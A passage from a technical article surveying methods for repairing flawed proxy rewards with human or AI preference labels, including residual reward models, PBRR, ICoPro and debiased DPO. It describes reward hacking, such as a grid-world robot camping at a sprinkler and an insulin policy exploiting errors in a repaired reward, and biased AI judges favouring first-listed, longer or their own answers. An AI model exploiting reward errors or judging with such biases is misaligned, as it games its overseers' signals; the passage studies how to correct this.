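| 1.5 | 0.5 | Right order, with differences a third of their proper size |
| 2 | 0 | Tie |
| 3 | −1 | Highest and lowest scores still in the wrong order |

*Residual Reward Models* includes a test of this kind, which reverses the sign of the handwritten proxy. The proxy's values were between roughly 0.01 and 1 in magnitude, a range of about 1, so the correction should have been able to reverse them. It did so on the button task, where the policy reached 100% success, although a policy trained on the reversed proxy alone learned nothing useful. Within 50,000 steps, or about 500 labels at the standard rate, the learned reward agreed with nearly all of the true preferences. On a door-unlocking task, however, the residual model learned more slowly than PEBBLE.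 The reversed proxy was worse than no proxy there because the labels first had to undo its effect on the policy.

The limit matters more for proxies with occasional large errors. The researchers guard against large scores by rescaling the proxy, but their paper describes this in two ways. In the main text, they subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, while in the appendix they only divide, and only if the standard deviation is above 1. According to the appendix, this made no difference to the reported experiments because their proxies were already small enough.

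Suppose a bug in a simulator gives a reward of 50 on one step in 10,000 and zero on every other step. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the appendix's formula does not rescale the scores, and a correction of at most 1 barely affects the bug's reward. Once the policy has learned to trigger the bug on half of its steps, the standard deviation rises to 25 and the rescaled gap between the two rewards falls to 2. This is the smallest gap the rescaling can produce for a proxy with only two values, and the correction can at most cancel it. Developers who expect errors of this kind need a wider limit on the correction, or the squared penalty from the original derivation.

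### Why a policy's own trajectories can hide the error

A correction can also fail because the labels contain no evidence of the error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this with a small grid world in which a robot should water tomatoes. The robot gets a true reward the first time it visits each tomato. One square contains a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy rewards the robot for going there. A robot trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

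Suppose the sprinkler is worth 10 proxy points per attempt and each watered tomato is worth 1. Two attempts by this policy and one by a reference policy, which waters three tomatoes elsewhere, might look like this:

| Trajectory | Tomatoes watered | Visits the sprinkler | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, attempt 1 | 2 | Yes | 12 | 2 |
| Policy, attempt 2 | 1 | Yes | 11 | 1 |
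| Reference policy | 3 | No | 3 | 3 |

A person comparing the policy's attempts prefers the one with two tomatoes, and so does the proxy. The two attempts' scores differ by 1 point whether the sprinkler is worth 10 points or none, so even thousands of labels like this one would contain no information about the sprinkler's value.

They can even make the reward worse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an attempt whose total reward is one point higher than another's has only a 73% chance of being preferred. If people always prefer the attempt with more tomatoes, training can reduce the loss by raising the reward for the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, which widens the gap. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a residual reward model in this grid world, the policy kept returning to those few tomatoes and never explored the ones in the top half of the grid.

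Comparing either attempt with the reference trajectory immediately reveals the proxy's error, because the person prefers the reference but the proxy scores it 8 or 9 points lower. The labels need to cover behaviour with and without the over-rewarded step, and a policy that has learned to exploit the proxy may no longer produce both. Language models can lose coverage in the same way during training.

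This may explain why residual reward models did so well on robot arms. A proxy that rewards moving towards an object brings the robot close to success, so its attempts differ in ways that matter to the labeller. The sprinkler, by contrast, takes the robot away from most of the task.

### Repairing a reward by comparison with a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), around this comparison. The developers supply a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current learned reward, samples k trajectories from that policy and k from the reference policy, and collects a preference label for each of the k² pairs that contain one trajectory from each policy. It then retrains the correction on all the labels collected so far.

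The training loss has three terms:

loss = preference loss
+ λ₁ · average over agreeing pairs of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²]
+ λ₂ · average over disagreeing pairs of g(preferred trajectory)²

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two trajectories in a pair, and g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ. A pair is agreeing if the original proxy and the person rank its two trajectories the same way. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the extra terms.

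The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The λ₁ term discourages corrections where the proxy already gives the right order, which prevents the widening described above.

The λ₂ term determines whether the correction raises one trajectory's reward or lowers the other's when both would fit the preference equally well. Suppose the proxy gives 3 points to the trajectory that a person prefers and 11 to the other. Adding 9 to the preferred trajectory's reward has the same effect on the preference loss as subtracting 9 from the other's, because the loss depends only on the difference. But the λ₂ term penalizes the increase by 81 · λ₂ for that pair and doesn't penalize the decrease, so training lowers the reward of the trajectory that the proxy overrated.

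This choice affects what the policy tries next. If training raises the reward for everything the reference policy does, the next policy imitates the reference. In the grid world, when the researchers removed the two extra terms, the robot went only to the reference policy's three tomatoes. If training instead lowers the reward for behaviour whose proxy reward is too high, the next policy moves to the behaviour with the next-highest proxy reward, which may be much better than the reference.

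The λ₂ term suits a proxy that over-rewards bad behaviour but is less suitable for one that under-rewards good behaviour. PBRR therefore weakens both terms as labels accumulate, setting each λ to 10 divided by the number of agreeing pairs.

A choice between four actions shows how quickly PBRR can work and where it can get stuck. The reference policy always chooses B:

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward, task 1 | True reward, task 2 |
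|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 8 |

In both tasks, the proxy first leads the policy to A. One comparison with B shows that A's proxy reward is too high, and the correction lowers A's reward below B's. The policy then moves to C, which has the next-highest proxy reward. In task 1, C is the best action, so one label is enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in a similar problem with n actions, choosing pairs at random would take n/2 labels on average to find the mistake.

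In task 2, the best action is D. But the person prefers C to B and the proxy already ranks them the same way, so the correction stops changing and the policy never tries D. The resulting policy is better than the reference policy but not the best possible. A correction limited to between −1 and 1 also could not lower A from 10 to below 2.

### What the guarantees assume

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of result, for different versions of PBRR. One is that regret, the measure from the bandit problems, with high probability grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights have known bounds, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It also requires a version of PBRR that uses comparisons with the reference policy only when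 they are informative enough, and otherwise compares the two policies, among those that could be optimal, whose difference is most uncertain.

This bound matches the bound for an earlier method without a proxy, up to a constant factor. It therefore shows that PBRR's way of choosing comparisons does not weaken the guarantee much, but it does not show that the proxy saves any labels. The experiments also omit the fallback, because finding the most uncertain pair of policies is impractical in large tasks.

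The other result applies to the version without the fallback. With unlimited labels and rounds, a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking relative to that reference, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. It also rules out hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, if the set of policies includes only the reference and the policies that are optimal for the repaired reward.

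The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors and cover every trajectory either policy can produce, that people judge a trajectory by how far each action falls short of the best one available, and that the two extra loss terms shrink to zero. The experiments instead used noisy labels based on total reward. Even if every condition holds, the guarantee is only as good as the reference policy, so it is useful if the reference is a competent insulin controller but almost useless if the reference acts at random.

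### Tests on four reward-hacking tasks

The experiments used the tomato grid world and three larger simulations. One is the traffic task that Laidlaw and colleagues used, in which autonomous cars block an on-ramp. In the insulin simulation, the proxy gives more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, so the policy keeps strict rules in place when few people are infected.

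Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives:

- training on the original proxy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy
- learning the whole reward from preferences
- learning the whole reward with the same kind of penalty
- a residual reward model
- a residual reward model with the penalty

After two updates of the reward, PBRR beat every alternative in three tasks and tied with the best one in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all the tasks, and always beat the reference policy. The penalty methods had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used the true reward to choose the type and strength of penalty. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

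Some of the other methods eventually reached similar rewards, but their performance often rose and fell as labels accumulated, so a developer without access to the true reward would not know which policy to keep. In the grid world, a reward function learned from scratch still gave reward for every visit to a tomato instead of only the first, even after 1,800 preferences, so the robot went back and forth in one place.

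The experiments that changed one part at a time suggest that both the loss and the comparisons matter. Without the two extra loss terms, PBRR was less stable and got less reward in all four tasks. Adding those terms to a residual reward model brought it up to PBRR's level only in traffic. The residual models in these tests kept the limit of −1 to 1, which may explain part of their failure in any task where the proxy's errors were larger than the limit.

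Learning became slower or less stable in three tasks when half of the comparisons were between two trajectories from the current policy, although the pandemic policy eventually outperformed the one trained with PBRR's usual comparisons. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference. The researchers conclude that a useful reference visits situations that the current policy doesn't, and that its performance matters much less. They also tried a grid-world proxy that penalised visits to three of the nine tomato squares. PBRR still came close to the best possible result, but needed more labels.

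The repair did not always last. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than before, performance held steady in the traffic simulation and improved in the pandemic simulation, but eventually fell in the insulin simulation. The insulin policy had therefore learned to exploit errors in the repaired reward that earlier policies had not reached and no label had corrected.

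The experiments also used a large number of labels by human standards, all produced by a program. Each round used 361 preferences in the grid world, 361 in the traffic simulation, 1,521 in the insulin simulation and 6,241 in the pandemic simulation. The 6,241 preferences come from only 158 trajectories, so people might need to make far fewer comparisons in a real project, but the experiments don't show how many.

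### A correction learned from an AI's labels

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) removes people from the process. Its reward for robot manipulation is the sum of two parts. A language model writes one as code, and an image network learns the other from the preferences of a vision-language model, which interprets both pictures and text.

They also use these preferences to improve the code. The language model proposes four reward functions at a time, and during training the program keeps the one that agrees with the most preferences. Programs more commonly keep the function whose policy completes the task most often, but in a hammering task this can select a reward that leads the robot to drive the nail in with the handle.

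For the image part, the vision-language model receives a few frames from each of two clips. It chooses the better clip and estimates how close each frame is to the goal. Training fits the network to these choices and encourages it to give more reward to frames with higher estimates. The frame estimates help identify which moments made one clip better, which the choice between clips does not show.

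Ni and colleagues limit each part to between −0.5 and 0.5. The code part can therefore create a gap of at most 1, and the image part can reverse any gap smaller than that. The equal limits prevent either part from always outweighing the other.

They call the image part a residual, but their loss trains it to explain the preferences alone, without first adding the code part, so it is closer to a second complete reward than to a correction. Suppose the code scores a blow with the hammer's handle 0.4 higher than a blow with its head. A true correction would keep changing until the sum ranked the blows correctly. A separately trained network might score the head only 0.2 higher, which would explain the labels reasonably well but still leave the handle with the higher total.

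The combination still worked much better than either part. On the hammering task, the success rate was 54% with the code alone, 49% with the image network alone and 98% with both. With stronger models, the separate parts reached only 55% and 63%. Across seven tasks with rigid objects, the combined reward averaged 99%, compared with 75.5% for Eureka, the best automatic alternative, which uses only code. It needed 500 preferences per task, a tenth as many as a similar method that compared single images. On a physical arm, the hammering policy succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 35% for the next best method.

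None of these preferences is a true label. The vision-language model chose the clip with more progress in 51.5% of cases, chose the wrong one in 15% and gave no preference in the rest, so about 77% of its choices were right. The correction would learn any systematic mistakes in those choices. The experimenters also made the robot arm invisible in the images to help the model focus on the objects, so in those tasks the image part cannot penalise a dangerous arm movement that leaves the objects in the right place.

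### Correcting values instead of rewards

Jiang and colleagues leave the proxy reward unchanged and correct the policy's Q-values, its estimates of what each action is worth. Their algorithm, ICoPro, chooses the action with the highest Q-value. A person watches short clips and can replace an action with a better one. For a state in which the person chose action h, the loss is

largest over all actions a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, h)

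where m(a) is 0 for the person's action and a fixed margin for every other action.

Suppose a car's Q-values are 5.0 for accelerating, 4.2 for changing lanes and 3.9 for braking, the person chooses to brake, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is (5.0 + 0.5) − 3.9 = 1.6. It falls to zero only when the Q-value for braking is at least 0.5 higher than each of the others.

ICoPro first trains on the person's actions alone. It then returns to ordinary learning from the proxy reward while keeping the margin loss. This second phase also spreads the effect of a correction to earlier states. For example, if a correction raises the value of braking, the actions that lead to a point where the car can brake also gain value. In states without a human label, the algorithm uses the highest-valued action from a recent copy of the network as the label. This keeps the proxy reward from quickly undoing what the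 person taught, but it also reinforces the network's own mistakes.

A corrective action is more specific than a preference between clips because it shows when the agent went wrong and what it should have done instead. However, the person has to know a better action, which is easy when steering a car but hard when controlling the joints of a robot arm. The current algorithm also requires a limited list of possible actions. And because the proxy never changes, the method produces a corrected policy, not a reward that developers can use to train another policy.

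The person labelled no more than 1% of the steps in these experiments. In the game Boxing, ICoPro scored 61.5, close to the simulated labeller's 66. Learning from the proxy alone scored 2, and learning from the corrections alone scored at most 25. ICoPro scored 48 without the network's own labels. The Atari results provide little evidence about repairing a bad proxy, though, because Jiang and colleagues trained the simulated labeller on the same simplified game reward that served as the proxy, so the labeller was better because it had already learned the game.

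The highway tests are more relevant because the labeller was trained on a reward that differed from the proxies. ICoPro quickly matched the labeller's performance with several proxies, while training on those proxies alone was unstable and often produced a worse driver. In a small test, real people gave ICoPro 500 corrections, and the proxy penalised only crashes. The car crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a policy that only imitated the same corrections, and it drove slightly faster. Jiang and colleagues do not establish which combinations of proxy errors and human errors the method can tolerate.

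## Training on many AI preference labels and few human ones

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) described a chatbot trained partly on preferences from a language model instead of from people. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the AI labels marked which of two responses was more harmless, and the human labels marked which was more helpful. Because the labels measured different qualities, neither kind could be used to correct the other. *RLAIF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared AI labels with human labels as alternatives for the same task. Later methods combine both on the same question, using a few human labels to correct many AI ones.

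### What AI judges get wrong

A language model that compares responses is usually called a judge, and its preferences are the proxy here. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges favoured the first of two responses in every language and on every criterion it tested. When judges compared the overall quality of each pair in both orders, they picked the first-listed response both times in 16.4% of cases and the second-listed one both times in 5.4%. GPT-4o-mini also favoured long responses by 11.3 points more than human raters did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less than the raters did. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

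Judges often favour their own writing too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B, so developers can't assume that one judge's biases apply to another.

Position bias is the easiest to handle. If developers show each pair in random order, the bias becomes noise, because no kind of response is more likely to be listed first. Reordering does not remove a preference for longer responses.

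### Why pooling follows the judge

Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, and a judge prefers it only 20% of the time. A reward model trained on both kinds of label learns the overall share of labels that favour the short answer. With 1,250 human labels and 3,750 AI labels, that share is

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30

so the model learns that long answers are better. More AI labels would only bring the share closer to the judge's 0.20, and giving the two sources equal total weight would raise it only to 0.40. The human labels would need more than 75% of the weight to put the answers in the right order, and at that point the AI labels would contribute little. Pooling does no such harm on pairs where the judge and people agree, which is why it often works reasonably well overall.

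### Direct preference optimisation

Most of the corrections for this problem build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt. The policy therefore implies its own probability q that response 1 beats response 2:

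q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [log (π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log (π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))]))

DPO adjusts the policy so that q matches the labels. If z is 1 when the labeller chose response 1 and 0 otherwise, the loss for one pair is

L(q, z) = −z · log q − (1 − z) · log(1 − q)

A judge can also give a label between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 when it is 90% sure that response 1 is better.

DPO saves labelling and compute because it uses a fixed set of labelled pairs and the policy doesn't have to produce new responses during training. This also means that training provides no feedback on new kinds of response the policy learns to give.

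### Subtracting the judge's error from the loss

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, apply the difference estimator to this loss. Their method, DeDPO, requires an AI label for every pair and a human label for a random subset:

loss = average over all pairs of L(q, AI label)
+ average over human-labelled pairs of [L(q, human label) − L(q, AI label)]

The first line trains the policy on the judge's preferences, and the second estimates how much the loss would change if people had labelled the pairs instead.

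Because L is linear in the label, the whole loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with altered labels. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label a. A pair with a human label z gets the target

a + (number of all pairs / number of human-labelled pairs) · (z − a)

If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. When the judge gives response 1 a label of 0.9 and a person prefers response 2, the target is

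0.9 + 4 × (0 − 0.9) = −2.7

A negative preference probability makes no sense for a single pair, but it gives the right average over similar pairs. Suppose there are four pairs like this one, where people would always choose response 2 and the judge always gives 0.9. On average, one of the four has a human label, so the targets are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −2.7. Their average is 0, the same as with four human labels, whereas pooling would give 0.675. The debiased loss is unbiased for any judge because the one human label cancels the judge's error on all four pairs.

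The drawback is that the average target is noisy. It is 0.9 if none of the four pairs happens to get a human label, and −0.9 if two do. A single human label can also dominate the update. The gradient of the loss is proportional to q minus the target, so when q is 0.5, a target of −2.7 pushes the policy 6.4 times as hard as an ordinary label of 0. The push never reaches zero, because q can't be negative and so can't reach the target. The other three pairs counteract it only if the network treats all four as similar. A network that memorised each pair separately would follow the judge on the unlabelled pairs and push q ever closer to 0 on the labelled one.

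Pham and colleagues filled half of every training batch with human-labelled pairs. This changes the multiplier from 4 to 2 and the target from −2.7 to −0.9, but the expected loss stays the same because each human-labelled pair appears three times as often as each other pair.

### What "doubly robust" means

Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust because it stays correct if either of two inputs is correct. One input is the judge's prediction of what people prefer, and the other is the probability that each pair had of getting a human label. The bias that remains in the average target is

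(AI label − human preference) · (1 − true labelling probability / assumed labelling probability)

The estimate is biased if the judge and the assumed chance of a human label are both wrong. Suppose a certain kind of pair had a 1 in 4 chance of getting a human label, but the developers think it was 1 in 2. A judge that is wrong by 0.9 on these pairs leaves a bias of 0.45, while one that is wrong by 0.1 leaves a bias of 0.05. If the developers chose the pairs at random themselves, they know the probability exactly, so even a very inaccurate judge adds no bias.

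Pham and colleagues prove that, when the labelling probability is known, the squared error of the learned preferences shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the total number of pairs, including those that only the judge labelled. This doesn't make AI labels as good as human ones, because the proof holds the human share fixed and its constant can grow with the inverse square of that share. If developers keep adding AI labels to the same 1,250 human ones, that share falls and the bound eventually gets worse.

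As with the difference estimator, the correction is too small if the judge learned from the same human labels. The experiments show signs of this. When the image model being trained supplied its own labels, they agreed with people 95% of the time by the end of training, compared with 83% for an external judge, but the debiased loss reached a higher final score with the external judge.

### Results with 1,250 human labels

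Pham and colleagues trained image generators on two datasets of human preferences. They kept 5,000 pairs from each, with human labels on 1,250 and labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that interprets images and text, on the other 3,750. The main automatic measure was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. On the dataset where the judge agreed with people 83% of the time, the average scores were:

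| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, pooled | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, debiased | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.02, so the debiased loss was clearly better than pooling and about as good as training with four times as many human labels. On the other dataset, where the judge's labels matched human labels 93% of the time, the gain over pooling was only 0.02 to 0.03, as expected when there is less bias to remove.

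Human raters saw a smaller difference than one might expect from these scores. About 20 people compared around 800 pairs of images without knowing which model made which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the debiased model to the pooled one 54.1% of the time, and the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the debiased one 54.0% of the time. Part of the advantage in PickScore may also come from how the 5,000 pairs were selected. The researchers used PickScore to choose the clearest ones, and with a random 5,000 the gain over pooling fell from 0.20 to 0.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gain remained large on another measure, the share of prompts on which a model's image scored highest.

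CLIP, an older image model, agreed with people only 50% of the time, but the debiased loss did nearly as well with its labels as with Qwen's. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random until half were wrong, the debiased loss scored 21.65, better than pooling (21.56) but worse than using the 1,250 human labels alone (21.76). CLIP's errors probably follow patterns that a network can learn from the labelled pairs, whereas random errors do not. Pham and colleagues accordingly do not claim that their method is always at least as good as ignoring the judge. It always uses the judge's labels at full strength and has no equivalent of the tuned λ, which would reduce the weight of an uninformative judge.

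### When the human labels come from another model's responses

Developers often already have human preferences on responses that other models wrote, but those pairs are not a random sample of the new ones. Xia and colleagues developed two methods for this case. The first, DB-DPO, is the debiased loss with each human-labelled pair's correction multiplied by the importance weights of its two responses. The judge must also label these pairs so that the method can measure the judge's errors. When nobody knows how likely the older source was to produce its responses, a classifier can estimate the weights by learning to tell the two sources apart. The researchers trained one classifier on each half of the data and applied it only to the other half, for the same reason that a judge shouldn't learn from the labels that correct it.

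In their error bound for DB-DPO, the number of human labels appears only in the ratio

rate at which judge and people disagree / number of human labels

so halving the disagreement helps as much as doubling the human labels. Errors in the estimated weights also matter less when the judge is good, which is the same kind of double robustness.

The second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry formula can fit this only with an infinite gap in reward, and DPO may then keep moving the policy away from the reference despite β. DIPO instead maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's, minus a KL penalty. Each update has four steps:

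1. The current policy writes one new response to each prompt, and the reference policy writes two.
2. The judge estimates how likely people are to prefer the new response to each of the other two.
3. The method estimates the judge's bias from the old human-labelled pairs, with weights that make them stand for responses from the current and reference policies.
4. It subtracts that bias from the judge's estimate and updates the policy to raise the result.

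DIPO takes more computation than DPO because the policy generates new responses throughout training. The human labels stay the same while the policy changes, so the weights have to correct for a growing difference between the labeled responses and the ones the policy generates.

### What the efficiency result covers

Xia and colleagues prove that a version of the DIPO estimate is efficient, meaning that with enough data no other well-behaved estimator has a lower variance. This result applies to estimating how often people would prefer one fixed policy to another, and doesn't show that training with DIPO produces the best possible policy.

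It also requires the judge to report exact probabilities, whereas DIPO's correction uses the judge's yes-or-no choices, which add noise. The judge's error must also shrink towards zero as the data grow. The method is meant to correct for judges with a permanent bias, but such judges fail this condition. With the correct weights, the estimate would still be unbiased for these judges, but it might not be the most precise available. A separate bound limits how far the final policy falls short of the best one after training, but it includes a term for how well the optimisation worked, and the theory doesn't guarantee that this term is small.

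### Tests with deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on writing positive film reviews, summarising forum posts and answering single questions. They gave each judge a known bias. The review judge chose the first-listed text when two scores were close, the summary judge favoured longer summaries, and the dialogue judge favoured text to which its own model assigned a high probability. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time.

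A reward model supplied the target labels for the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogue. No people did any labelling for these experiments. By default, 20% of the pairs had target labels: about 1,000 of 5,000 for reviews, 2,950 of 14,764 for summaries and 2,500 of 12,478 for dialogue. The table gives each policy's win rate, as judged by the model that supplied the target labels. Reviews were compared with the starting model's reviews, summaries with the dataset's reference summaries, and dialogue replies with the dataset's preferred replies.

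| Method | Reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pooled labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| DB-DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| DPO, target labels on every pair | 89.9% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| IPO (DIPO without the correction), pooled labels | 70.2% | 65.6% | 58.8% |
| DIPO | 73.5% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| DIPO+ | 86.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| IPO, target labels on every pair | 89.5% | 78.3% | 63.6% |

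DB-DPO closed 29% to 55% of the gap between training on pooled labels and training on a full set of target labels. When only 5% of the summary pairs had target labels, it still beat pooling, with a win rate of 69.5% compared to 67.1%. The gains were smaller when a different model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the results, and DIPO then did slightly worse than pooling on summaries. Each win rate comes from a single trained policy, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training.

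DIPO+ adds a second estimate of the win rate, which uses only the target labels. Its large gains are hard to interpret because adding this term also halves the effective strength of the KL penalty, and the main comparison doesn't include ordinary DIPO with a weaker penalty. The experiments show that correcting the judge's labels works better than using them uncorrected. But they don't include a policy trained on the 20% of target labels alone, so they don't show how much the AI labels added.

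The researchers limited DB-DPO's estimated importance weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, which left the weights little room to affect the results. Replacing them all with 1 lowered the win rate on summaries by about half a point, which was within the margin of error. The evidence for correcting the judge's bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for reusing labels from very different responses.

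### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Another approach replaces AI labels with human ones where the AI judge is likely to be wrong. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given split of pairs between human and AI labellers, then chose the split with the highest predicted performance.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors in the AI labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on these labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair with a correct label, while strong disagreement suggests a mistake, so the method reverses those labels without human review. People label pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the reward model gives the label little support.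 The next reward model trains on the AI labels that look most reliable and on the human labels, which are repeated several times to give them more weight. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 74.7% of the time on a dialogue dataset, while the reward model agreed 89.6% of the time with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On a summary dataset, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. The improvement per human label was about 16 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs for dialogue and 5 times as large for summaries. Chatbots trained on the resulting labels also had higher win rates than chatbots trained on a full set of human labels (58.1% versus 55.7% on dialogue). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, so people might not agree with those results.

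The choice of pairs explains less of this success than it seems to. When Xu and colleagues kept the routing but stopped repeating the human labels and removing doubtful AI labels, agreement on the dialogue data rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Random selection might also do much better with those two steps added.

Routing tends to miss a judge's consistent errors, which debiasing corrects best. If a judge always prefers longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels learns to reward length and agrees strongly with the biased labels. Those pairs then look easy, so routing doesn't send them to people. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, that is fewer than 50 checks, which is enough to reveal a judge that is badly wrong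 but probably not one that is wrong in a consistent way on a tenth of the easy pairs.

A judge's stated confidence is also a poor guide to which pairs need human labels. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a recent GPT model to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 pairs of sentences. The model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, yet its predictions were off by three times as much as sampling error could explain, and its confidence didn't track its error. Choosing pairs by even a reliable measure of uncertainty can waste human labels, because the judge may be unsure about a pair on which people disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, reports that even trained annotators repeatedly met pairs on which they couldn't choose with confidence.

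Lail therefore estimates separately the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among people and the uncertainty that comes from the judge's limited information about their views. Sending people the 10% of items with the most uncertainty of the second kind removed 83% more error than sending them the 10% with the most total uncertainty. A much simpler rule, sending the items with the fewest labels so far, did about as well. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating an estimate of whether the judge agrees with people on each pair, because any initial division into reliable and unreliable labels may carry over the judge's bias.

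### How the labelled pairs were chosen

These methods make incompatible assumptions about where the human labels come from. DeDPO requires the human-labelled pairs to be a random sample, or at least requires a known probability that each pair is labelled. DB-DPO allows the human-labelled responses to come from another policy, but that policy must have a nonzero probability of producing every response in the new data, and the prompts must be of the same kind. Routing deliberately selects an unrepresentative set of pairs for human labelling and relies on its predictor to find the errors.

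Applying a debiased loss to routed labels can therefore be worse than pooling. In the earlier example of four similar pairs with AI labels of 0.9, suppose people prefer response 1 in three pairs and response 2 in the fourth, so the correct average is 0.75. A good router sends only the fourth pair to a person. The debiased loss weights this pair as if it represented all four, which makes its target −2.7 and the average 0. The policy would learn that people never prefer response 1. Replacing the fourth pair's AI label with the human label gives an average of 0.675, which is much closer to 0.75.

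Developers can combine the two approaches through inverse-propensity weighting if every pair has a known, nonzero chance of getting a human label and that chance is higher where the judge looks unreliable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies a similar design for ranking chatbots. It proves that reliable estimates require human sampling throughout, though the rate can be lower with a better judge. Small chances of a human label also make training noisy. If a pair has a 1 in 100 chance of a human label and the person changes an AI label of 0.9 to 0, the pair's training target becomes −89.1.

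## Weighting and scheduling the two rewards

A simpler way to use both rewards is to add them:

training reward = true reward + w · proxy reward

Unlike a learned correction, weighting leaves the proxy's errors in place and only controls how much they count. Most research on choosing the weight w comes from robotics and games, where a program can compute the true reward for every attempt but the reward is nearly always zero. Those experiments have unlimited true labels, so their results may not carry over to tasks where each label costs money.

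### The weight at which the best policy changes

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, two steps from a goal. It earns a true reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the attempt, and a proxy reward of 1 for every step towards the goal. Stepping back or standing still earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

| Behaviour | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.90 | 1.90 |
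| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.26 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

Walking to the goal earns 0.9 + 1.9w, and stepping back and forth earns 5.26w. The two are equal at w = 0.27, and above that weight the best policy never reaches the goal. The threshold is hard to guess from the size of the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot loses less by waiting, and the threshold falls to 0.02.

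A very small weight on the proxy is safe but may teach the policy little. The proxy is used because the true reward alone gives too little signal, especially with GRPO, where the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward. If a language model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of eight-response groups will contain no correct response.

For this reason, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted sum to train a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a four-part rubric for an AI judge. The reward was a weighted average of the judge's score and an automatic measure of the search results. It varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for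 a pass-or-fail reward, and improved two standard search measures by up to 6% and 6.7%. Both the judge's score and the automatic measure are proxies. The researchers used the expert grades to shape and test the rubric before training, but could not use them to correct it once the model began to exploit it.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that developers can add at any weight without changing the best policy. It starts from a potential Φ(s), which can be any function that gives a number to each state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

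F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up these rewards over an attempt. For three steps, the discounted total is

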